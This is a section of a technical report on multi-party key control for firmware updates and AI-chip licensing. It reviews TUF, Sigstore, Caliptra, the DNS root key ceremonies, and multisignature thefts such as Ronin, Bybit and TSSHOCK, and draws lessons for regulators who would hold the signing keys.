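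## Update systems that already require several signatures: TUF and Caliptra

The Update Framework (TUF) is a set of rules for delivering software updates safely even after an attacker has stolen some of the signing keys. It grew out of an updater for the Tor anonymity network. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) examined the update systems then in use and found that those that signed files relied on a single key's signature for each file.

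In 2008, an attacker broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora's staff unlocked the signing key by typing a passphrase on that server, so the attacker might have captured both. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, but an attacker with the old key could have done the same.

At about the same time, an attacker made Red Hat's system sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed its special hardware had stopped the attacker from copying the key, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the malicious packages. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who can get any file signed as if they had the key.

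### Four roles with separate keys

TUF divides the work among four roles. Each has its own keys, its own t of n rule and a small file to sign:

- The root file lists the public keys for all four roles, including root itself, and the number of signatures each role needs.
- The targets file lists the updates that may be installed, with their hashes.
- The snapshot file gives the current version of the targets file, so an attacker cannot mix old and new files.
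- The timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot. A computer signs a new one every few days or weeks.

These are multisignatures. The program that fetches updates, called the client, checks each signature separately and counts them. The Update Framework's specification allows it to count only one signature from each key.

The root keys should be offline, but the timestamp key has to be on a connected computer that signs automatically, and the snapshot key often is too. Samuel and colleagues recommend a single key for each of these two roles and a threshold for root and targets, even if it is only 2 of 2. They also suggest generating the keys with different software, a precaution that could have limited the damage from eMudhra's faulty script. They warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store several together, and keys stored together offer no more security than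 one key.

The analysis of stolen keys assumes that the thief can also answer the client's requests, for example by running a download server. One possible attack is a freeze, in which the thief hides new updates by serving old files.

| Roles whose keys the thief has | Can install malicious software | Can freeze updates |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires |
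| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires |
| Targets | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires |
| Root | Yes | Yes |

A thief with only the online keys therefore cannot install malicious software, but can keep a known flaw unpatched for a time that depends on the files' expiry dates. On 9 June 2026, the Thomson Reuters (2026) status page for its TUF system listed a snapshot file expiring on 18 June, a root file expiring on 4 June 2027 and a targets file expiring on 8 June 2027. A thief with only the timestamp key could have hidden updates for about nine days, and one who also had the snapshot key could have hidden them for almost a year.

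That system also requires only one signature for every role, including root. TUF supports a quorum but does not require one. Foundries.io, which sells an update service for connected devices, requires one signature for root and two for the list of production updates by default, according to its manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*.

Expiry dates protect people who want updates. When a root file expires, the client reports a possible freeze and won't install anything, but the old software keeps running, which might suit the owner of a smuggled AI chip. The expiry check also depends on the client having the correct date, and Samuel and colleagues note that an attacker who can change the system clock may escape detection.

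### Replacing one key in a 3 of 5 root

Suppose signers A, B, C, D and E have the root keys under a 3 of 5 rule, and version 8 of the root file lists their public keys. E loses its private key. The group can replace it like this:

1. E generates a new key pair.
2. The group writes version 9, which lists the old keys of A, B, C and D and the new key of E.
3. At least three keys from the version 8 list sign the file, and so do at least three from the version 9 list. A, B and C appear on both lists, so their three signatures are enough.
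4. A client that has version 8 downloads the new file, confirms that its number is exactly 9 and counts the signatures against both lists. It then saves version 9 and looks for version 10.

Counting signatures against the old list stops outsiders from appointing themselves, and counting them against the new list confirms that enough of the new keys work. If all five signers changed their keys at once, they would need six signatures, three from old keys and three from new ones.

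The group has good reason to hurry. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least three of the five, which would lock the group out, is 0.12%. With E's key already gone, losing two of the other four is enough, and the chance rises to 1.4%. The same numbers apply to forgery if a thief has E's key, since the thief then needs only two more.

If the group loses three keys, nobody can sign version 9, and the publisher has to get a new root file to every client by some other route. If thieves get three keys, the specification advises assuming that they have already installed malware on the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

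A client that has been offline for years downloads every missing root file in order and checks each one against the version before it. This lets an old machine catch up without help, but it also keeps retired keys dangerous. Suppose a thief has E's old key and, years later, finds the old keys of A and B. The thief can sign a false version 9 and give it to a machine that still has version 8. The expiry date on version 8 does not prevent this, because the client checks the date only on the last root file it reaches, and the thief can choose that date. Signers therefore need to destroy the private keys they retire.

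A root file of this kind would improve Petrie's 2024 design. If A's licence key leaked, the regulators could replace it without waiting for the chip maker to issue new firmware. The chip would need to save the root file's latest version number somewhere its owner could not reset, perhaps in another fuse counter. A thief with the firmware key could still remove the whole check. The 2025 design could not use TUF's procedure without extra memory, because its blocks lose all their data when the power goes off.

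### Sigstore: five people, and a server they can overrule

Sigstore is a free service that lets open-source developers sign software by logging in to an online account instead of looking after a long-term key. Its root of trust uses TUF with offline keys and requires signatures from three of five keyholders. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the keyholders as spread across different places and organisations. They come from companies and academic institutions that contribute to the project, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. Under the plan in *A New Kind of Trust Root*, the first five keyholders would create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream.

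An older copy of Sigstore's *root-signing* records lists the five keyholders as of July 2022: Joshua Lock, Bob Callaway, Dan Lorenc, Marina Moore and Santiago Torres-Arias. Lock had just replaced Luke Hinds, one of the original five. Each key was on a YubiKey, a small USB security device. The same five people signed both the root and the targets files. This kept the number of offline keys down, but it also meant that three stolen keys would be enough to sign both. The snapshot and timestamp keys were in Google's cloud key service, where an automated job used them to renew files with a two-week lifetime.

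The five keyholders sign the list of public keys that belong to Sigstore's own servers, not developers' software. One of those servers, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate whenever a developer logs in, without asking the keyholders. An attacker who took over Fulcio could issue certificates in any developer's name and use them to sign malicious software. A 3-of-5 root doesn't prevent this, but it lets the keyholders withdraw trust from Fulcio's key afterwards. Sigstore could not recover if the attacker controlled the root keys instead.

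Regulators would face the same problem if they used a joint root key to authorise a working key. Their quorum would choose which working key the chips trusted, but a single server could then use that key to issue licences without the quorum's approval.

Sigstore partly makes up for this by recording Fulcio's certificates in a public log. A program that verifies a signature must check that the certificate is there. Developers who check the log can then spot certificates they never requested. A licensing scheme could copy the idea by making chips reject any licence without a signed receipt from a public log. A thief with the working key would then have to publish each forgery or compromise the log as well.

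Replacing a root file can also break old software. When Sigstore planned a root file in a newer format, it warned that versions of its signing tool Cosign from before August 2023 would not work with the new file, even though the new root made no functional changes. Users could install a newer Cosign, but a chip that checked root files with code in ROM could not be updated to read the new format.

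### Caliptra: a vendor's signature and an owner's

TUF usually runs as software on a computer that has already started, while Caliptra makes a similar check in hardware before the computer starts. Caliptra is an open design for a small security processor that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, hosts the circuit designs and code.

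Caliptra's founders make or buy most of the world's AI chips, but their support does not mean that any particular product contains it. NVIDIA's Hopper chips, for example, went on sale before the first version of Caliptra was finished.

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from two parties. The vendor is the company that makes the chip, and the owner is usually the cloud company that runs it. This arrangement lets a cloud company refuse a firmware version that the vendor has properly signed. In version 2.0, the code in Caliptra's ROM makes these checks:

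1. It hashes the list of vendor keys that comes with the firmware and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It confirms that the fuses do not mark the vendor keys used for this firmware as revoked, and then verifies the vendor's signatures.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys, compares the result with the owner hash that the chip supplies, and verifies the owner's signatures.
4. It rejects the firmware if its security version is below the minimum recorded in the fuses.

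Each party signs once with ECDSA and once with a quantum-resistant scheme, either ML-DSA or LMS. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signatures but would still need the two quantum-resistant ones. However, the vendor may keep both of its private keys in the same HSM, where a thief could steal them together, so the four signatures do not amount to four independent signers.

The vendor's list has room for four ECDSA keys. If one leaks, the vendor can revoke it by burning a single fuse on every chip, then sign with the next key. MSI had no such option for its Boot Guard root keys. However, owners can still decline the update that burns the fuse. The spare keys also need protection from the start, because a thief needs only one of the four.

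The chip can read the owner hash from fuses written after the sale, or another part of the chip can supply it each time the power comes on. If the hash is left as all zeros, Caliptra accepts any owner key that comes with the firmware. A thief with the vendor's keys could then create their own owner keys and provide the second set of signatures too.

The two-party rule protects cloud companies from a vendor's mistakes and leaks. It gives a licensing scheme little protection, even when the owner key is properly set, because the owner is the party that the licence is meant to restrain. A company that wanted to run unlicensed chips could sign altered firmware as the owner and would then need only the vendor's stolen keys.

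### Making a regulator the second signer

The simplest change would be to give the regulator the owner's role. The factory would burn the hash of the regulator's public keys into the owner fuses and lock those fuses before the chip was sold. Caliptra would then reject firmware that the regulator had not approved, even if a thief had every vendor key. This would fix the main weakness in Petrie's 2024 design, in which the firmware key can override all the licence keys.

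However, the cloud company would lose its own veto, and urgent security patches would have to wait for an official. If the regulator lost its keys, the chips could still start with firmware it had already signed, but they could never load a new version. This lockout would be milder than running out of licences, but it would get worse with each newly discovered flaw.

A third set of signatures would let the cloud company keep its veto. Caliptra would need new ROM code, fuse space for another hash, and a different firmware format, so only future chips could support the third set.

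Threshold signatures could add the regulator without changing the chip, since Caliptra would still receive ordinary owner signatures. The cloud company and the regulator could generate a joint 2 of 2 key for each algorithm, so that neither could sign as the owner without the other. For the quantum-resistant signature they could use a scheme like Mithril, but Caliptra uses ML-DSA at its highest security level, and the data figures given earlier for Mithril were for the lowest. With LMS they could use Haystack, which needs a trusted dealer. Either way, the chip would have to stop the company from replacing the joint key with one of its own.

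If the group included only one regulator, that regulator could block every update. A 2 of 3 rule among the cloud company and two regulators would avoid this, but the two regulators could approve firmware against the company's wishes. To keep the company's signature required, the group would need a rule such as "the company, plus either regulator". The FlexHEG proposal would go further and have states approve updates.

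The regulator would also need to know what it was signing. If the vendor sent only a finished file, the regulator could check little more than whether the file had arrived intact. To detect that a licence check had been removed, it would need the source code and a way to rebuild the identical file from that code.

The checks above cover Caliptra's own firmware, but a licence check would probably be in the main processor's firmware. Version 2.0 can check other firmware against a signed list of hashes, but the chip maker has to design the chip so that nothing starts without that check. A regulator whose signature covered only Caliptra's firmware could not stop the vendor, or a thief with the vendor's keys, from changing the chip's other firmware.

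### Bootloaders that count maintainers' signatures

Small devices often have neither a Caliptra processor nor a reliable connection to an update server. In *ASSURED*, Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018) argue that TUF and Uptane, its version for cars, are a poor fit for large fleets of such devices because the manufacturer has to deal directly with each one. Neither system confirms that a device has installed an update.

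Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* describes a simpler alternative. A bootloader, the program that starts a device and loads its main firmware, stores several maintainers' public keys and accepts an update only if enough maintainers have signed it. The working version runs on an STM32F4, a common microcontroller, and reads updates from a microSD card. It uses ECDSA signatures and needs no special security hardware.

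Microcontrollers have little memory, but with ECDSA a quorum takes up hardly any of it. With a 256-bit curve, each public key and each signature is 64 bytes. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger, even with the smallest version of ML-DSA:

| Rule | ECDSA keys and signatures | ML-DSA keys and signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 128 bytes | 3.7 kB |
| 2 of 3 | 320 bytes | 8.8 kB |
| 3 of 5 | 512 bytes | 13.8 kB |

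The device also has to verify two or three signatures instead of one, which slows start-up if it repeats the check each time. None of this would matter to an AI chip that checked its firmware once at start-up, but it would in Petrie's 2025 design, where each block has only about 40,000 transistors. Five ML-DSA public keys take up 52,480 bits, and ROM needs roughly one transistor per bit, so the keys alone would not fit. A block could instead store a 256-bit hash of the key list and receive the keys with each licence, though this would mean sending more data.

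One of Tolkachev's listeners asked what would stop firmware signed by a quorum of two maintainers from overwriting the bootloader and its keys. Nothing on the STM32F4 fully prevents this. The bootloader can write-protect its own part of the memory, but firmware with enough privileges can turn that protection off. Two maintainers could therefore use one malicious release to remove everyone else's keys, including the vendor's.

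Tolkachev accepts this limit. The design assumes that the vendor and the maintainers all want the device to be secure, and its main purpose was to avoid relying on one person for releases. A 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 rule stops a single rogue maintainer only if the others review the firmware before they sign. To stop approved firmware from changing the rules, the hardware must let only the bootloader write to the memory that stores them. A chip that enforced licences against its owner's wishes would need the same protection for its list of regulators' keys. Otherwise, one flawed release approved by the regulators could erase the keys.

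## The internet's root key: several keyholders and one complete key

Regulators could keep a joint root key offline and use it only to authorise the working keys that sign licences. The domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers, has used a similar arrangement since 2010. Its root key signs other keys about four times a year.

A server called a resolver looks up names for its users. It starts from the root zone, a file that lists the servers for .com, .de and every other top-level domain. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures:

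1. The root key signs a short list of public keys. One of them is the zone key of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.
2. Verisign signs the root zone with its zone key. The zone includes a hash of .com's public key.
3. The .com key signs a hash of example.com's public key, and example.com's key signs its address.

A resolver that checks signatures follows this chain up to a trust anchor, as RFC Editor's *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* explains. The anchor is the root's public key, which the resolver already has.

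A thief with the private root key could sign a list containing a zone key of their own. With that zone key they could sign a false root zone, and then a false .com key and a false address for a bank. They could do all this without Verisign's key, but they would have to deliver the false answers themselves, for example by controlling a network the resolver uses, because the real root servers would keep sending genuine ones. A browser would also check the bank's website certificate, which comes from a separate system.

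### Seven people in a ceremony

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after the root key. It belongs to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names. IANA uses the key only at scripted ceremonies, which normally alternate between secure sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people from four roles:

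| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | The ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Reach the HSM and the smartcards | One of two controllers for the first safe and one of two for the second |
| Activate the HSM | Three of seven crypto officers |

Each site has its own seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community with no ties to IANA, ICANN or Verisign. IANA and ICANN staff fill the other roles. Nobody may hold two roles or have access to both the root key and Verisign's zone key.

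Each officer uses a metal key to open a deposit box inside one of the safes and takes out a smartcard in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. Three officers insert their cards into the HSM one after another. The signing equipment has no network connection, so staff bring in Verisign's request on removable media. They check its hash to confirm that it is the right request, and then the HSM signs it. Verisign normally receives enough signatures for three months, each valid for no more than 21 days.

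IANA chose these combinations of people so that, if 5% of them are dishonest, the chance of finding a complete dishonest group is below one in a million. The formula from the worked calculation gives a similar answer. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%, and the chance that at least one of two controllers is dishonest is 9.75%. With one particular administrator and one particular witness, the total is:

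0.0038 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00000009, or about 1 in 11 million

Without the officers, it would be 1 in 42,000. Both figures assume that people turn dishonest independently. That is a reasonable guess for officers from different countries and employers, but the four staff members could all follow the same improper instruction from a manager.

### The cards unlock the key but do not contain it

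The complete root key is held in a hardware security module (HSM) that requires a quorum of smartcards to activate. The cards hold pieces of the activation data. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so the PIN offers no protection against someone who has the cards.

When IANA generates a key, it makes four complete, encrypted backups, two for each site, in addition to the copies in the working HSMs. The backups are stored on smartcards or backup HSMs. Another seven outsiders, the recovery key share holders, hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. They keep their cards in different parts of the world and must prove once a year that they still have them. If every working HSM failed, five of the seven would have to help restore the root key.

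The two thresholds suit different jobs. If each person is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, routine signing under the 3 of 7 rule would be impossible 0.0006% of the time, and recovery under the 5 of 7 rule 0.38% of the time. IANA rarely needs recovery, so it can tolerate the higher failure rate, and requiring five shares makes it harder for share holders to misuse a stolen backup.

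The crypto officers have less power than a 3 of 7 rule suggests. Their cards are in deposit boxes in ICANN's building, and the officers hold only the keys to the boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what to do if the officers cannot attend and the existing signatures are about to expire. If there is no time for the officers to send their keys, staff film themselves drilling open the boxes, and then sign. IANA's rules forbid doing this without good reason, but the cryptography does not prevent it. A threshold signature would prevent it if the officers kept their shares at home, but if five officers lost their shares, nobody could sign with that key again.

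In a 2008 consultation, the US government considered splitting the key itself. One option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have given several organisations a share each, and some or all of them would have combined their shares to reconstruct the key. The complete key would still have existed in one place each time they used it, so this would not have been threshold signing.

### Publishing the recordings

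Outsiders can check much of what happens at a ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), the record of a ceremony in El Segundo on 11 February 2026, includes the planned script, a copy annotated during the event, recordings from three cameras, logs from the signing computer and an HSM, and the computer's entire operating system with a hash. Anyone can watch live, and a few observers can attend in person, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025).

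This makes secret misuse harder. A dishonest group would have to enter the room, open the safes and replace the numbered bags without leaving a trace in the access logs or the video. Officers or auditors might notice any trace before the next ceremony. Viewers can also compare what people did with the script, and programmers can inspect the software that sent the request to the HSM.

But cameras cannot show what happens inside the HSM. If its random number generator were faulty, or a hidden flaw let someone extract the key, the ceremony would still look perfect. Publication mainly exposes misuse after it happens, so a thief who already had the key could use it until resolvers stopped trusting it.

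### A jammed safe, a pandemic and an abandoned key

In the first ten years of ceremonies, IANA never needed the spare day it reserves after each one. On 11 February 2020, staff were replacing a lock in El Segundo when a safe would not open, even with the correct combination. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, writes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (2020) that drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the attempt set off the lock's defences. The ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the fault had not put the safe's contents at risk.

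The pandemic was a bigger problem because it affected nearly all the officers at once. IANA had planned the next ceremony for 23 April. In March Davies set out three options: an international quorum as usual, a later date with only US-based officers, or a ceremony with staff alone. By the end of the month some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies (2020) was not confident of reaching a quorum. If each officer had an independent 5% chance of being away, any given five of the seven officers would all be missing less than once in three million times, but a travel ban made such an absence likely.

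According to Domain Incite (2020), the existing signatures lasted until the start of July, after which resolvers that checked signatures would have begun to fail.

IANA chose the third option, with changes. It had considered drilling the boxes, but February's experience with the safe made that unattractive, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Four officers sealed their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four different staff members in California. The officers watched by video as staff opened the bags and used the keys. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that only seven people were in the secure facility and that ICANN's board had approved the plan.

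One network operator, Myasoedov (2020), had warned that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. At this ceremony, the outside officers could watch and object, but staff had everything they needed to sign, so the quorum no longer physically prevented them from signing without the officers.

The staff signed nine months of material instead of three, so IANA did not need another ceremony until February 2021. Signing further ahead also added a security risk, because authorising signatures would already exist for any future Verisign zone key that a thief stole. IANA's revised rules therefore let it hold back the later signatures and release them over time.

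Threshold signing could have let the officers sign from home. Davies asked afterwards whether the system should depend less on physical separation and more on "logical sharing of essential elements", but IANA returned to in-person ceremonies in 2022.

IANA generated a replacement root key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs protecting it had reached the end of the manufacturer's support. It then bought HSMs from another maker and generated a new key in April 2024. A regulator would have to plan for the same problem, since AI chips might trust a root key for longer than an HSM maker supports its devices.

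### Replacing the key in October 2026

IANA has replaced the root key twice, in 2018 and on 11 October 2026. It aims to do so every three years, but the pandemic and the abandoned key stretched the second interval to eight. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes the new public key |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
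| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA is due to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA is due to remove the old key from the root zone |

Most resolvers can add a new root key automatically. Once the new key appears in the root's list of keys, and the old key has signed that list, a resolver starts a 30-day timer. If it can still validate the new key when the timer ends, it adds the key to its trust anchors. Resolvers had 21 months to complete this process, and their operators could also install the key by hand or through a software update.

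Some resolvers report which root keys they trust. Most of them had added the new key once the 30 days were up, and more than 95% had after about 500 days, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). These reports come from a sample, and several resolvers can use the same address, so the true figure may differ. Confusing reports of this kind led ICANN to postpone the first replacement from October 2017 to October 2018.

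On 15 October 2026 ICANN announced that the second replacement had gone to plan. It had heard that some systems were affected and was still assessing whether the new key was the cause, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

The known failures were isolated. An administrator reported that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered. An ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed when its owner turned on signature checking. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* collected these cases and found no major outages. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported that the first replacement also caused "minimal disruption". Neither notice states how many systems were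 affected.

Resolvers will still trust the old key until January, so IANA could return to it if the new one caused problems. At the February ceremony, IANA had already signed back-out versions of the key list so that it could undo an earlier stage. Its next key, planned for 2027, will use ECDSA instead of RSA, though a large quantum computer could break either.

An emergency replacement would be harder. IANA says it can publish an interim key within 48 hours of a theft, but resolvers that update automatically trust a new key because the old one signed it, and a thief could sign a new key too. Publishing a successor years in advance helps, because most resolvers will already trust it. IANA currently has no successor in reserve, since it generates the next key only after each replacement.

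### What a regulator's root key could borrow

Regulators could copy the separate roles, the different thresholds for signing and recovery, the public ceremonies, and the practice of giving devices a successor key before they need it. Signing individual licences in public might reveal a customer's plans, but a root key used only to sign working keys could be used in public without revealing much confidential information. Replacing the root key regularly would test whether chips could still accept a new one before a leak made replacement urgent.

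A ceremony that takes most of a day cannot sign 23,000 licences a second, so software would still have to sign them with the working keys. Verisign's zone key has the same role in DNS. It signs the root zone without the crypto officers, whose quorum does not check each change.

The officers also have no say over policy, such as which countries or companies may have a domain. They confirm that staff follow the script and sign Verisign's request. If they stayed away, IANA would treat their absence as an emergency and work around it. By contrast, a regulator might refuse to sign because it did not want a particular company to run its chips. If regulator A hosted the HSM and the cards of B and C were in A's building, A could drill open a box and overrule them. Regulators that expected to disagree would need to keep their own keys or shares, under a multisignature or a threshold signature. Location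 matters too, since both of IANA's sites are in the United States. Davies has raised the possibility of opening sites elsewhere, but each would add running costs and another target for attackers.

The biggest difference from AI chips is that a resolver's owner wants the new key, because lookups fail without it, and can turn off signature checking in an emergency. Even so, up to 5% of the resolvers in the sample had not learned the new key after 500 days. The share could be higher among AI chips, because some owners would refuse the update to keep using a leaked key.

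In 2026, about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still listed the 2010 root key, seven years after IANA revoked it. This is fairly safe because IANA deleted its copies in 2019. But if a regulator replaced its root key because someone had stolen it, the thief would still have a copy after the regulator deleted its own.

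## Thefts in which the required number of signers was reached: Ronin and Bybit

Companies that hold cryptocurrency have used t of n rules for years, and thefts from them are the best record of how attackers get past such rules. A blockchain, the public ledger that records who owns what, carries out any payment with a valid set of signatures and cannot reverse it afterwards. A chip would likewise accept a forged licence if it carried a valid set of signatures.

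### Ronin, 2022: four keys in one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis runs for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which released their deposits when five of nine computers, called validators, had signed the withdrawal. Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine.

In March 2022 attackers gained access through a Sky Mavis employee and reached the company's four validators, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). They needed a fifth signature, which they got from the validator of the Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis, which was struggling with heavy demand, to sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers found and used it.

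On 23 March the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* puts the combined value at roughly $625 million. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had no proper system for spotting large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

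A 5 of 9 rule sounds strict, but Sky Mavis's four keys could all fall in one break-in. Suppose each organisation has an independent 5% chance of a break-in each year, and five other organisations hold one key each:

| Who controls the keys | Chance of forgery in a year |
|---|---|
| Nine organisations with one key each | 0.0033% |
| One organisation with four keys, five with one each | 1.1% |
| The same, but the first can also obtain a fifth signature | 5% |

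The leftover permission made the bridge about as easy to rob as one with a single key.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five out of nine validators because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so withdrawals could now stop if any two validators fell behind. It also planned to increase the number of validators to 21, and eventually to more than 100. The extra validators would make theft harder only if other organisations ran them.

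Regulators should therefore count organisations rather than keys. If A and B hired the same contractor to run their signing servers, one break-in at the contractor could satisfy a 2 of 3 rule. Regulators should also expect temporary arrangements like the DAO's. A regulator short of staff might let another sign for it until the new year, and that permission should expire automatically.

Forged licences would be harder to notice than missing money, because no honest chip owner would lose anything and a smuggler would not send in attestations. Sky Mavis raised $150 million towards reimbursing its users, but regulators could not undo computing that a chip had already done.

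### Bybit, 2025: honest signers and a false screen

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its ether in a Safe account, the type of multisignature that Porechna uses as an example. At least three people had to approve each transaction. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request gave the attackers control of the account, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The attackers took more than $1.4 billion.

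Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft, traced it to Safe, which supplied the signing software. A Safe developer had downloaded a malicious project, and the attackers used the developer's computer to get into Safe's cloud systems. They were active there from 5 to 17 February and kept to the developer's working hours to avoid attention, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. On 19 February they altered the web page where signers reviewed transactions.

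The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes the altered code as highly targeted. Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025) reports that the code disappeared from Safe's systems two minutes after the theft. According to DL News, Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, and Safe said the investigation found no flaw in the code that counts signatures.

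Bybit's signers were honest and nobody stole their keys, but they all relied on a web page from one supplier. If ten signers had been required instead of three, the other seven would probably have seen the same false page. The signers could also have checked the transaction on the hardware device that held the key, but they approved it without checking the full details there, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft*.

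Each regulator would need its own software, from a different supplier, to decode a request and show what it would do. This matters most when one signature covers many licences. An official cannot tell from a Merkle tree's final hash which licences it covers, so if regulator A's server supplies both the hash and the description, B and C are in the same position as Bybit's signers. B and C should each receive the full list of requests and calculate the hash themselves.

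The request that Bybit's signers approved was also far more dangerous than an ordinary payment, because it changed who controlled the wallet. Regulators would face a similar danger if they used the same keys to sign licences and to change the list of trusted keys. An attacker could then disguise a new key list as a routine batch of licences. TUF's separate root keys would prevent this, because a chip would reject a key list signed with licence keys.

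### Drift and Binance, 2026: approvals nobody could take back

On 1 April 2026 the trading platform Drift lost about $285 million. According to BlockSec (2026), two of the five members of Drift's Security Council had signed harmful transactions in advance, after phishing or misleading requests. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) quotes Drift as describing a "rapid takeover" of the council's administrative powers.

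Approvals on Solana, the blockchain Drift uses, normally expire after about 90 seconds. The attacker used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, so the signatures could be used whenever the attacker was ready. Two signatures were also enough to act immediately. *285m gone*, published by Blockaid, which sells a product to prevent such thefts, says that only days earlier Drift had switched to requiring two of five signatures with no waiting period.

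Licences in Petrie's 2024 design have no date, so a chip owner who tricked two regulators into signing some could save them for later. An expiry date would help if the chip had a reliable clock. Regulators could also add a waiting period of a few days before changes to the key list take effect, during which any of them could raise the alarm. This would delay the urgent replacement of a stolen key, unless the rules let regulators skip the wait with more signatures.

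The Bybit theft was the largest until 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), Binance's own systems signed the attackers' transactions, and nobody stole its keys. Donnelly does not describe a rule requiring t of n signers, so the theft is weak evidence about thresholds, but it is relevant to the automatic signing that a licensing scheme would need.

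Exchanges let software approve withdrawals because customers expect their money quickly. At Binance, one of the signed instructions gave the attackers lasting control of a wallet holding more than $2.5 billion, and changing the wallet's key would not have cancelled that instruction. If the servers of regulators A and B both signed whatever arrived from a shared request system, an attacker inside that system could get both signatures. So each server would need its own limits, such as a maximum number of licences per customer per day, and should never be able to sign a change to the key list.

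### TSSHOCK, 2023: one signer could recover the whole key

Threshold signatures introduce a risk that multisignatures avoid. The signers exchange messages calculated from their secret shares, and faulty software can leak the shares through those messages. The security company Verichains began examining threshold ECDSA software in 2022. Verichains (2023) describes three attacks, named TSSHOCK, and nine vulnerable projects. In eight of the projects, one dishonest participant could recover the complete private key after one or two signatures. In the ninth, recovering the key required two dishonest participants.

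The protocol requires each participant to prove, during setup, that certain numbers it publishes have the right form. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* traces the attacks to mistakes in implementing this proof. One project had sped up the proof by cutting the number of random challenges from 128 to one. A cheating participant has a 50% chance of passing each challenge, so passing all 128 is practically impossible, but passing one takes only a couple of tries.

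When Verichains published its findings in August 2023, five of the nine projects had fixed their software, and it listed a sixth, Swingby, as fixed in one place and unfixed in another. Axelar had not fixed its code but said its network did not use it for threshold ECDSA. Zengo had stopped maintaining its version, and Verichains could not reach the owner of ING Bank's. Several projects had passed security audits. In 2019, one auditor had reported the mistake behind one of the attacks but rated it as low severity, and the developers' first fix was inadequate.

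Verichains demonstrated the attacks on private test networks and reported no thefts that used them. But the other signers would have seen nothing unusual during an attack, so Verichains advised users to generate new keys after fixing the software. Refreshing the shares would not stop a thief who already had the whole private key, and AI chips with the public key wired in could not switch to a new key.

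INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66016* (2025) describes a similar flaw in another library, where a missing check let one malicious signer reconstruct the full key. The developers have since patched the flaw.

In May 2026 somebody used flaws of this kind to steal from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. The network had halted in March 2023 after Verichains showed it a working TSSHOCK attack, and had then fixed that flaw. THORChain (2026) reports that a new participant joined on 13 May and two days later emptied one of the network's five vaults of about $10.7 million. The network's automatic defences stopped further trading only after the money had gone.

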